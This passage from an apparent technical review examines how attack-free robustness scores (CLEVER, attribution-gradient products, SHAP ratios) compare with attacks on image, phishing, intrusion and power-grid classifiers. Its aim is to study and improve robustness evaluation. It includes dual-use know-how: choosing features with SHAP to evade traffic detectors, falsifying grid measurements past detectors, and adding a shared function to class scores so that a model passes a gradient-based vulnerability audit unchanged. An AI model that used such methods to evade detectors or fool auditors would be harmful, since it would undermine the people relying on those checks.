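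A follow-up in July tested the step size directly. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran 10-step PGD on the two kinds of data with five step sizes. These are the results for UNSW-NB15, with the farthest that a feature could move added for the largest budget:

| Attack | Step size | Farthest possible move at ε = 0.30 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
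| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | One full step | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

The index falls as the attack is allowed to move a feature farther. PGD beats FGSM once it can use the whole budget, as expected. The smallest step had almost no effect, since its index of 0.776 is about the same as the clean accuracy of 0.774 that the paper reports for this network.

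The experiment settles the matter, but the paper's explanation of it contains an arithmetic error. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not to the full budget of 0.30 as the paper states. PGD therefore falls short at large budgets, whereas the paper says it falls short at small ones because projection cuts the steps off. At small budgets, a feature that keeps moving in one direction ends up at the edge of the budget, where FGSM would also put it.

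Rajhans and Khawarey recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but PGD reaches the edge of the budget only if a feature's gradient never changes sign. With a somewhat larger step, PGD can still reach the edge after some sign changes. They also describe the problem as specific to standardised tabular data, although it occurs with images too whenever the steps add up to less than the budget.

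The error matters when validating an attack-free score. PGD's average success rate against the phishing network was 17%, about half that of the cruder attack, so a score could agree perfectly with the PGD results and still underestimate the risk.

#### Changes that no web page could have

It is less clear whether either attack describes a real threat. According to the July paper, the phishing features take only two or three values. If half the pages have a yes-or-no feature, its standard deviation is 0.5, so switching it from no to yes changes it by two standard deviations. A budget of 0.3 standard deviations moves it only 15% of the way, to a value that no web page can have.

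In the traffic data, the July study converts three text fields, including the network protocol, into arbitrary whole numbers, so a slightly higher protocol number has no meaning. Other features constrain each other; for example, packet counts limit byte counts. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that their attacks ignore such constraints, and they leave attacks that respect them to future work.

This especially weakens the gradient half of a product score. For a yes-or-no feature, an attacker cares about the effect of switching it, and in a nonlinear model the slope at the current value may be a poor guide to that effect. An attribution covers a larger move, from the baseline to the current value, so it may be more informative. But it is simpler to flip the feature and read the new output, which takes one forward pass per feature.

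### LIME weights that line up with the gradient

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) combine attributions and gradients to improve a model during training. They flag an image feature as suspect if its LIME weight or gradient is large, or if its LIME weight varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image. They use a reference model to help decide whether the attention to a feature is justified. They then hide the suspect features, penalise the gradients at those features, add FGSM examples and repeat.

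This rule flags a feature on any one warning sign, so it catches features that the product score can miss because only their attribution or only their gradient is large. In the two-feature classifier, with thresholds of 0.5 for attribution and 1.5 for the gradient, the rule flags the first feature for its large gradient and the second for its attribution.

Wang and colleagues also propose a number for each input, the alignment between the gradient and the LIME weights:

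alignment = Σ gᵢ|βᵢ| / (‖g‖₂ · ‖β‖₂)

where βᵢ is the LIME weight and g is the gradient of the predicted class's score. They interpret a low value as a sign of vulnerability, because the model is then most sensitive to features that the explanation doesn't consider important.

If the numerator used absolute gradients, this would be a product score divided by the lengths of the attribution and gradient vectors. It is the closest published formula to a product score found. Dividing by the lengths removes the dependence on scale, but also all information about the size of the gradient. The formula also leaves out the margin. For the two-feature classifier, with the attributions (0, 1) as LIME weights, the alignment is 0.45 with either bias, although one case needs three times the budget of the other.

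Another flaw in the formula as written is that it takes absolute values of the LIME weights but not of the gradient, so positive and negative terms can cancel. For a linear model with weights (1, −1) and an input of (1, 1), the alignment is 0 even though LIME can describe the model perfectly. The alignment therefore depends partly on how many features count against the predicted class.

The paper then derives what it calls a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. It sets the gradient to zero at every suspect feature, then divides the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's by the norm of the resulting gradient. For the two-feature classifier with a bias of 0, flagging only the steep first feature leaves a gradient norm of 1 and gives a bound of 1. An attacker who can change both features needs a change of only 1/3, so 1 is not a true lower bound for that attacker.

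Wang and colleagues assume that training has already made the gradients at the suspect features small, but small gradients can still add up. If 2,000 suspect pixels have gradients of 0.001 each, an ℓ∞ attacker gains 2ε from them, which the bound leaves out. The bound also uses only the gradient of the predicted class's score, though raising the rival class's score helps the attacker too, and its derivation treats the output as linear. So the result may be useful as motivation for the training method, but it can't certify that a model is safe.

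The trained models resisted attacks better. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01, accuracy under PGD was 71.4%, compared with 44.1% for the baseline, and on CIFAR-100 it was 42.0%, compared with 23.1%. But the method includes adversarial training, which could produce much of the gain without LIME, and the reported comparison doesn't separate their effects. The experiments also don't test whether inputs with low alignment are easier to attack, or whether the bound predicts the change an attack needs.

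### Impact divided by detectability

A score for power grids has been tested more directly, although it ranks features instead of models and contains no input gradient. Grid operators solve an optimisation problem called optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce, given the demand at different points. A trained neural network can approximate the solution quickly. Someone who falsifies the demand measurements could then distort the generator settings, unless a detector flags the measurements as inconsistent.

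Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, score each measurement by dividing two SHAP values:

Vᵢ = impact SHAP / detectability SHAP

The first value measures how much the feature influences the predicted generator settings. The second comes from the detector, an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce normal measurements), and measures how much the feature influences the reconstruction. The score is the first value divided by the second, so a high score means a large effect on the grid relative to the effect on the detector. A measurement with values of 6 and 3 has more impact on the grid than one with values of 4 and 1, but its score is lower, 2 rather than 4.

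To check the ranking, Chowdhury and colleagues changed one measurement at a time and searched for the largest change that a detector would miss. They recorded how much this change altered the predicted generator settings and added up the effects over 5,000 cases. They repeated this for six types of detector, including several that work quite differently from the autoencoder in the score. Then they compared the top 10% of features in each ranking:

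| Test grid | Measurements | Overlap, impact SHAP alone | Overlap, impact divided by detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 44 | 20–60% | 80% |
| 57-bus | 84 | 22–33% | 78–89% |
| 118-bus | 198 | 20–25% | 70–75% |

Random rankings would overlap by about 10%, so impact alone has some value, but dividing by detectability makes a large difference on all three grids. The top 10% is only about 20 features on the largest grid and five on the smallest, where an 80% overlap means four features out of five.

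The reference rankings aren't fully independent of the score. Both use the same neural network to predict the generator settings, so any error in that network affects both. The reference rankings also come from changing one measurement at a time, which leaves out attacks that keep several measurements consistent. The model predicts quantities instead of classes, so there are no misclassifications to count and no attack success rate to predict.

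Even so, this is better evidence for a combined score than exists for the product of attribution and gradient, and the reason is probably the choice of the second ingredient. To first order, an attacker's gain from a feature is

|gᵢ| · rᵢ

where rᵢ is the farthest that the attacker can move it. Detectability limits rᵢ, because a change to a closely monitored measurement has to stay small. Dividing by detectability therefore brings in something that the impact score lacks. An attribution doesn't provide rᵢ. It depends on how far the feature already is from its baseline, and the attacker may have much more or much less room than that.

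This suggests a different product for phishing and intrusion data. An evaluator could multiply each gradient by the change a real attacker could make to that feature, using zero for features the attacker can't control, and compare the sum with the margin. In the two-feature classifier with a bias of 0, fully protecting the first feature would raise the attacker's required budget from 1/3 to 1, a benefit that the feature's attribution of zero does not reflect. Chowdhury and colleagues compare their score only with impact SHAP, so it is unknown whether multiplying gradients by the change an attacker could make would have matched the reference rankings as well or better.

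### Attributions as a guide to which feature to change

If attributions help show where a model is vulnerable, changing the features they pick out should fool it more often than changing others. Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, in *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026), tested this on a neural network that detects malicious network traffic from the first packets of a connection. The model's F1 score on ordinary test data was above 99.9%.

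The researchers computed SHAP values on 100 malicious connections and used them to choose a single feature. Changing that feature in a separate set of 100 malicious connections made the detector accept 94% of them as harmless. When the researchers chose features at random, with up to three attempts per connection, they succeeded in 54% of cases. The two figures may not refer to the same 100 connections, but with samples of this size, a 40-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

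The result supports using attributions to find an exposed feature, and the finding also held for connections that hadn't contributed to the explanation. It doesn't show that attributions can measure how exposed the model is. The successful changes were large, and Mangiacapre and colleagues describe the detector as "relatively robust to minor perturbations". Attacks limited to small changes could therefore have rarely succeeded, even though the feature had a very high attribution.

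Random choice is also a weak baseline. The study doesn't compare SHAP with a ranking by gradient, or with trying each feature on a few connections and keeping whichever works best. The random attempts produced much the same ranking of features as SHAP, so direct trials would probably have found the exposed feature too. SHAP reduces the number of trials and helps a defender decide where to look first, but trials are still needed to establish the vulnerability.

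Other attacks often change features that explanations don't emphasise. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* compares the features that attacks change with the features that explanations highlight, for several kinds of image and malware classifiers. On average, 45% of the adversarial samples for each model had a low correlation between the changed and highlighted features. A defender who protected only the features with high attributions could miss many of those attacks. The explanations there describe the altered samples, so even a high correlation doesn't show that an explanation of the original input would have predicted the attack.

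## Scores misled by missing gradients: CLEVER and tree ensembles

Scores built on the input gradient can rate a fragile model as robust. In these scores, a small gradient counts as a sign of safety, but the gradient can also be small because the output changes in jumps, with flat stretches in between. This problem affects CLEVER, a well-known attempt to estimate how large a change any attack would need, and tree ensembles, which are common in security work.

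### How CLEVER works

Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient gives a poor distance estimate when the slope changes on the way to the decision boundary. CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) therefore uses the steepest slope anywhere near the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a simple argument. If the margin M can't fall faster than L per unit of change, an attacker needs a change of at least M/L to bring it to zero. For an ℓp budget, L is the largest value of ‖∇ₓM‖_q within a chosen radius R of the input, where the ℓq norm is again the dual norm. The argument only holds within that radius, so the guaranteed distance is

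min( M(x) / L, R )

For the margin 1 − 4t² from the earlier examples, the slope at the input is zero and the true distance is 0.5. Within a radius of 1, the steepest slope is 8, so the guaranteed distance is 1/8. Within a radius of 0.5, the steepest slope is 4, and the guarantee improves to 1/4. Within a radius of 0.1, the steepest slope is 0.8 and the ratio of margin to slope is 1.25, which is too large because the margin falls faster farther out. The cap then reduces the result to 0.1.

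Finding L exactly is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the input, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each one, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper limit as L.
4. Divide the margin at the original input by L, and cap the result at R.

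This gives the score for one rival class. For an untargeted attack, CLEVER repeats the procedure for every rival and takes the smallest score.

The third step is needed because the largest value in a sample usually falls short of the true maximum. According to extreme value theory, if the suitably rescaled maximum of a growing sample settles into a distribution, it can only be one of three types. The reverse Weibull is the type with an upper limit:

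G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a

G(y) is the probability that a batch maximum is at most y. The parameter a is the upper limit, b sets the spread, and c sets the shape.

The fitted curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for at least 93% of the images in every network. This suggests that the curve describes the sampled maxima well, but the test can't detect a steep region so small that none of the 512,000 points landed in it. A ReLU network could have such a region, because each linear piece has its own gradient and the steepest piece may be very small.

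The sampled points also lie far from the input. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 numbers, and in a ball with that many dimensions, practically every uniformly drawn point is at least 99.9% of the way from the center to the edge. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5 under the ℓ2 norm, while the attacks they ran on ImageNet models often needed a change of only about 0.6.

### The original tests

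Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks, four each on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Their attacks, CW and an iterated version of FGSM, eventually succeeded on every image, so they compared CLEVER with the size of the change that each attack needed. These are some of the ℓ2 averages for attacks aimed at a random class:

| Network | Change found by CW | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 |
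| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.624 | 0.307 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |

Both defences are early. Defensive distillation retrains a network on another network's class probabilities, and a bounded ReLU stops rising once it reaches a ceiling.

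A valid lower bound cannot exceed the change that an attack found, but CLEVER's average score exceeds the average change found by the CW attack in 5 of the 33 ℓ2 comparisons. Three of the five involve the bounded ReLU defence on MNIST, which doubled CLEVER's score while the change found by CW became slightly smaller. Weng and colleagues interpreted the higher score as evidence that the defence works. But a bounded ReLU has a slope of zero at its ceiling, so missing gradients may already have inflated the score here.

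Individual images show the same problem. For Inception-v3, the CLEVER score exceeded the size of the CW attack's change on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Each such score is provably too high, because an adversarial example exists within the distance that CLEVER rates as safe. Weng and colleagues note that the gaps were fairly small. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the score was above the CW change on at most 4% of images.

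CLEVER doesn't rank the three ImageNet models well either. In the table, its order is the reverse of CW's, although the CW distances differ by less than 10%. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the scores were much further below the distances that attacks needed. Inception-v3 scored 0.002 for random targets, while iterated FGSM needed a perturbation of 0.012.

CLEVER also takes a lot of computation. The full procedure uses 512,000 gradients for one image and one target class, which took about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3 on the study's graphics card. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, but even 50 batches use 51,200 gradients, several times as many as AutoAttack.

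### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a model that is easy to attack but gets a very high CLEVER score. He places a rounding function in front of an ordinary, undefended network:

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

With c = 255, the function h rounds each feature up to one of 255 steps between 0 and 1, so its graph is a staircase. The steps are about as fine as those in an ordinary image file, so the network works almost exactly as before.

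Suppose the network's margin is 0.1 and falls by 5 per unit as one feature rises. Without rounding, the attacker needs a change of 0.02. With rounding, the margin stays constant until the feature crosses a step, then drops by 5/255, or about 0.0196. Six crossings make the margin negative. Depending on where the feature starts, that takes a change between 0.0196 and 0.0235, so the model is about as fragile as without rounding.

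But the gradient is now zero everywhere except at the steps, where it is undefined. A random point has practically no chance of landing exactly on a step, so CLEVER records 512,000 zeros. The ratio M/L is then infinite, and the score is capped at R, the highest possible value.

This is gradient masking, which Goodfellow defines as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms. The gradient may be too small or too noisy, or it may point in the wrong direction, and the developer may not have intended this. The adversarial examples are still there, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them.

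CLEVER's theory doesn't cover a true staircase, because it requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps and points out that the chance of sampling a ramp can be made arbitrarily small. A full CLEVER run on a CIFAR-10 image samples about 1.6 billion feature values, so to be missed entirely, the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in 1.6 billion of each step. If a point did land on a ramp, the slope there would be enormous and the score far too low. But standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent such narrow ramps at most pixel values, so on a computer they become jumps again.

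Numerical rounding can also remove gradients by accident. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into a value s between 0 and 1, has a slope of s(1 − s). At an input of 20, s is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. Goodfellow's practical concern is that an evaluator who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or CLEVER has failed.

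### Masking in published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that masking was common in research at the time. It examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference, all presented as white-box robust but without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' threat models. The sample is small and from a single conference, but these defences had already passed their developers' own tests and peer review.

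Some of the defences contained steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. For steps without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, including the rounding, but computes the gradient with the rounding replaced by a smooth function that behaves similarly, often one that returns its input unchanged. In the staircase example, BPDA recovers the slope of 5 and the attack works again.

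### The reply to Goodfellow

CLEVER can use BPDA too. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 100 ImageNet images and a DenseNet-121, a large image classifier, with an added step that reduces the images to 3 bits per colour channel or compresses them as JPEGs. The CLEVER scores with BPDA were 19% to 28% lower than for the network without this step, so the step no longer inflated them.

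Weng and colleagues make three other points in CLEVER's defence. CLEVER uses the logits, so saturation in the final conversion to probabilities doesn't affect it. It samples from a wide area, so some samples are likely to fall outside a small flat region around the input. And it is meant for developers, who know how their own model processes an input and can replace any step that masks the gradient.

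These points answer only part of the objection. Using logits doesn't help with saturated units deeper in the network, and wide sampling doesn't help with a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere. The paper also doesn't report CLEVER scores for the masked networks without BPDA, which would have shown how badly the original score fails.

BPDA can itself produce a score that is too high. With 3-bit images, each step is 0.125 wide. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and falls by 1 for each unit increase in a feature's rounded value, and the feature is 0.001 below the next step. A change of just over 0.001 raises the rounded value by 0.125 and makes the margin negative. CLEVER with BPDA estimates a distance of 0.1, about 100 times too large, because it uses the slope of the network without the rounding. An attack that uses BPDA still runs the real model forwards, so the change of class would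 show up in the model's output.

The same paper introduces a second-order version of CLEVER for networks without sharp corners. It uses the gradient norm at the input, b, and the largest curvature within the radius, a:

distance = ( −b + √(b² + 2aM) ) / a

For the margin 1 − 4t², b is 0 and a is 8, so the formula gives the exact distance, 0.5. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, neither version was consistently better, and both had average scores about four to seven times smaller than the changes CW found. On a staircase, the curvature is also zero almost everywhere, so the second-order version would fail in the same way.

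### Which part of the objection survives

CLEVER can give a reasonable estimate if the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient and has a good smooth substitute for it. Goodfellow accepts that this may be possible. His complaint about silent failures still stands, because the evaluator cannot tell from the score that a substitute is needed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey, agrees with him and describes CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

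His more general point, that an estimate of a bound isn't a bound, doesn't depend on masking. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares CLEVER's estimates of L with exact values for small networks. For networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on average. An error of that size makes the estimated distance about 59% too large. On synthetic data, the estimate was 28% too high, which makes the estimated distance too small, a safer error. Taking the largest gradient in a random sample gave estimates 42% too low on the digits and 33% too low on the synthetic data, so CLEVER's extreme-value fit improved the estimate only a little on the digits.

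CLEVER can also make large errors in individual cases even when its average error is small. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found an average error of only about −1% compared with a validated method. But during the training of one network, CLEVER estimated L at about 127 after one pass through the data and below 4 after all the others. The validated method showed that the 127 was wrong, which an evaluator with only CLEVER's figures could not have known.

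A certified method avoids the problem by never underestimating L. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) works out which ReLU units might switch on or off within the radius and assumes the worst case for each entry of the gradient. If someone built Goodfellow's steep ramps from ReLU units, the method's bound on L would include their slopes, so the guaranteed distance would be tiny, which is overcautious but would not make a fragile model look safe. For small networks, the paper's certified distances are within a factor of two to three of the exact ones.

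CLEVER remains a standard example of estimating L by sampling, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents it as one. Using it as an estimate is reasonable, but the name "lower bound" is too strong, because sampling cannot guarantee one.

### Tree ensembles have no useful gradient

Goodfellow had to add a staircase function to a neural network, but a decision tree's output already has that shape. A tree compares features with thresholds, such as whether a web address is longer than 60 characters, and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. With that threshold, lengthening an address from 40 to 50 characters doesn't change the output, but lengthening it from 60 to 61 may change it a lot. XGBoost, a popular program for tabular data, adds up the outputs of many trees, and a random forest averages them, so their outputs are also flat between thresholds.

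In their July 2026 study, Rajhans and Khawarey attacked XGBoost models and random forests on four security datasets: phishing pages, UNSW-NB15 traffic records, NF-ToN-IoT (traffic from internet-connected devices) and HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic). For the first two datasets, each model had 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 6 splits for XGBoost and 12 for the random forest. For the other two, each model had 100 trees, with maximum depths of 5 and 8. The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

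Two of the attacks show the effect of missing gradients. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates the gradient one feature at a time, by changing the feature slightly and dividing the change in the model's output by the size of the step. If no threshold lies within the step, the estimate is exactly zero. Square Attack, which doesn't estimate a gradient, tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, which it calculates from the model's output scores.

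These are the robustness indices, or average accuracies over ten budgets from 0 to 0.3. The first two attacks used 300 test inputs. HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted class, used 120:

| Dataset | Features | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 48 | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Phishing | 48 | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
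| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

On the phishing data, ZOO makes XGBoost look almost perfectly robust. Its index of 0.980 implies an average success rate of about 0.1%, compared with about 63% for Square Attack. ZOO also misranks the models. It rates XGBoost as more robust than the random forest on all four datasets, while Square Attack gives the opposite order on three.

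The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was stable across five repetitions with different random seeds. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset, with standard deviations of at most 0.035. A lack of queries doesn't explain ZOO's failure, since on the phishing data it had 980 per input at each budget, while Square Attack had 150.

ZOO didn't fail completely in every case. Rajhans and Khawarey write that XGBoost's index under ZOO is between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four datasets, but their table has 0.886 for UNSW-NB15. They attribute ZOO's better results on random forests to smoother boundaries. A random forest's output is also flat between thresholds, but these forests could have many more of them. A tree with 12 questions in a row can have up to 4,096 different outputs, compared with 64 for 6 questions, so a small step is more likely to cross a threshold in the deeper tree.

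Rajhans and Khawarey also tested whether a larger search would help ZOO. On the phishing data, estimating the slope for more features or running up to 200 iterations instead of 20 didn't improve its results against XGBoost. They conclude that the flat surface itself causes the failure. But they didn't vary the size of the step that ZOO uses to measure the slope. If a threshold is 0.2 away, ZOO can't detect it with a step of 0.0001, however often it repeats the measurement, but would detect it immediately with a step of 0.25.

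The low indices under Square Attack depend partly on where the software places the thresholds. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 is at least one standard deviation away, so the attacker can't reach it with a budget of 0.3. If the rule is "less than 1 means no", any reduction turns a yes into a no. The study doesn't report the thresholds, so some of XGBoost's apparent weakness on the phishing data could come from values that no real page has. Rounding such features before classification would remove that part of the weakness.

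### A product score for trees is always zero

SHAP values work well with trees. TreeSHAP, the version that Rajhans and Khawarey used, computes them exactly for a given way of filling in hidden features. But the product score also includes a gradient factor, which is always zero or undefined for trees.

Take a detector with one feature that gives a score of 1 if the feature is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. With a reference value of 0, two inputs compare as follows:

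| | Input 0.51 | Input 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Product score | 0 | 0 |
| Change needed to reach the threshold | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The first input is 40 times closer to the threshold, but the product score is zero for both. It would also be zero for all eight models in the previous table, whose indices under Square Attack range from 0.184 to 0.793. Dividing the margin by the gradient doesn't help either, because every estimated distance is infinite.

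Using SHAP values alone doesn't solve this, since they are the same for both inputs. An evaluator could train a smooth neural network to imitate the trees and use its gradients, but the score would then partly reflect the network instead of the trees. A more direct solution is to replace the gradient with the change in output when a feature moves by the attacker's full budget. With a budget of 0.1, lowering the feature changes the output by 2 for the first input and by 0 for the second. This works in this example because it tests the change an attacker would make, which also makes it a simple attack.

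### What a stronger attack can reveal

Gradient masking makes weak attacks fail, just as it makes scores misleading. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER has the same flaw as testing with attacks. ZOO's results on XGBoost are as misleading as a zero gradient, so running only ZOO would be no better than computing a product score.

A success rate, however, can be corrected. If Square Attack finds an input that fools XGBoost, running the model on that input confirms the error, regardless of what ZOO found. Several attacks can also be combined by counting an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. Adding an attack can then raise the measured success rate toward the true one but never lower it.

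Recomputing a gradient score gives no such correction, because sampling a staircase function more often just produces more zero gradients. BPDA can repair the score, but the evaluator first has to suspect a problem, and most of the warning signs come from attacks. Athalye and colleagues list several, including one-step attacks that beat iterated ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and success rates that stay below 100% even when the attacker may change the input without limit. These signs don't identify the cause. For example, FGSM beat PGD on the phishing network because PGD's steps were too small, not because the network masked its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it without designing a special attack for each model.

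No single attack is always the strongest. On the UNSW-NB15 random forest, even ZOO did more damage than HopSkipJump. Square Attack had only 150 queries per input, so a longer search might have lowered the indices further.

Comparing a CLEVER score with an attack is informative mainly when the attack succeeds with a smaller change than the score, which shows that the score is wrong for that input. If the attack needs a much larger change, either the score is too low or a stronger attack exists, and only further attacks or a certified bound can narrow the gap.

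## Attributions that change while robustness does not

Gradient masking can mislead both weak attacks and attack-free scores. A developer can also change a model's gradients and attributions while its vulnerability stays the same, in some cases without retraining the model. This matters if the model needs an acceptable vulnerability score to be bought or approved.

### Adding the same function to every class score

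Most classifiers turn their class scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens if we add the same function of the input, g(x), to every class score. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(g(x)), which cancels out. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so do the decisions, the loss and the gradient of the loss. But the gradient of a single class score becomes

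∇(z_c + g) = ∇z_c + ∇g

Since g can be any function, this gradient can be anything. To give class c the score h(x), a developer only has to choose g = h − z_c.

Suppose a classifier with two features gives class A the score 3x₁ and class B the score x₂. At the input (1, 1), it predicts A with a margin of 2. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 reaches the decision boundary.

| Function added to both scores | Gradient of A's score | ℓ1 norm | Product score for A, with Gradient×Input | Margin divided by its gradient norm |
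|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0.5 |
| −3x₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100x₂ | (3, 100) | 103 | 10,009 | 0.5 |

All three versions make the same decisions, and an attack that follows the loss gradient takes the same steps against each. Yet a score built on A's gradient can make the classifier look perfectly safe or very fragile. The margin avoids this problem because it is the difference between two class scores, so the added function cancels. A product score computed from the margin is 10 for all three versions.

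A developer can even remove the predicted class's gradient for every input by subtracting the largest class score from all the class scores. If the model outputs the results, the predicted class's score is always exactly 0, so its gradient is zero. Software that computes the softmax routinely does this subtraction to avoid numbers too large for the computer, so someone reviewing the code might see nothing unusual.

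Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Then they drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show the image regions that matter for a class. In heatmaps computed from the class scores, the altered network appeared to rely on the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. The demonstration covers only a few images, but adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged for any input. Further training wouldn't correct the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

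For the same reason, ordinary training leaves g undetermined, and two honestly trained models may differ in it. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients still look meaningful in practice. They suggest that a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, and that its gradient reflects this typicality more than it reflects the classifier's decisions. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 to strengthen or weaken this second role. Gradients from a strengthened network were better than a standard network's own gradients at identifying the pixels the standard network could do without. A network trained with a gradient penalty gave similar results. Srinivas and Fleuret didn't attack any of these networks, so the experiment doesn't show how robust they were.

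Lerma and Lucas advise against using gradients of class scores to interpret a model and favour using the probabilities instead. This solves the problem for heatmaps, but probabilities are a poor basis for a vulnerability score. If a developer multiplies the class scores by 10, the gradient of a probability can almost vanish, as can that of the loss, while the margin divided by its gradient norm doesn't change. An auditor who receives only probabilities can still calculate the margin as log(p_A/p_B), unless the service rounds the smaller probability to zero.

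### Large gradients and the features a model relies on

Even when nobody has tampered with the model, a large gradient may not mark a feature that the prediction depends on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), tested this by ranking the pixels of each image by gradient size. They made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels of each image and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, then trained a new network on each and compared the accuracies. For example, if the accuracy is 70% with the top fifth of the pixels and 60% with the bottom fifth, the difference is 10 points, and the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. A negative difference means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

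| Dataset | Network | Difference, ordinary training | Difference, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and larger |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | About the same as for a random ranking | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when less than 40% of the pixels remain | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative when less than 40% of the pixels remain | Mostly positive |

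On all four datasets, the difference grew with the budget used in adversarial training. The findings also held for the gradient of the loss, so functions added to every class score can't explain them.

Retraining shows which pixels contain useful information, but the original network may have used others. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, one above the other in random order. The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of the ordinarily trained networks were nevertheless large on both the digit and the pattern, whereas those of the adversarially trained networks were large only on the digit.

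When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients were also large only there. Shah and colleagues conclude that an image's gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, and they call this feature leakage. They prove that it can occur in a simplified version of the problem, for a network with one extremely wide hidden layer.

A large gradient on the meaningless pattern is misleading as an explanation, because the prediction didn't depend on that part of the image. But it may still be an accurate sign that an attacker could change the prediction by drawing something there.

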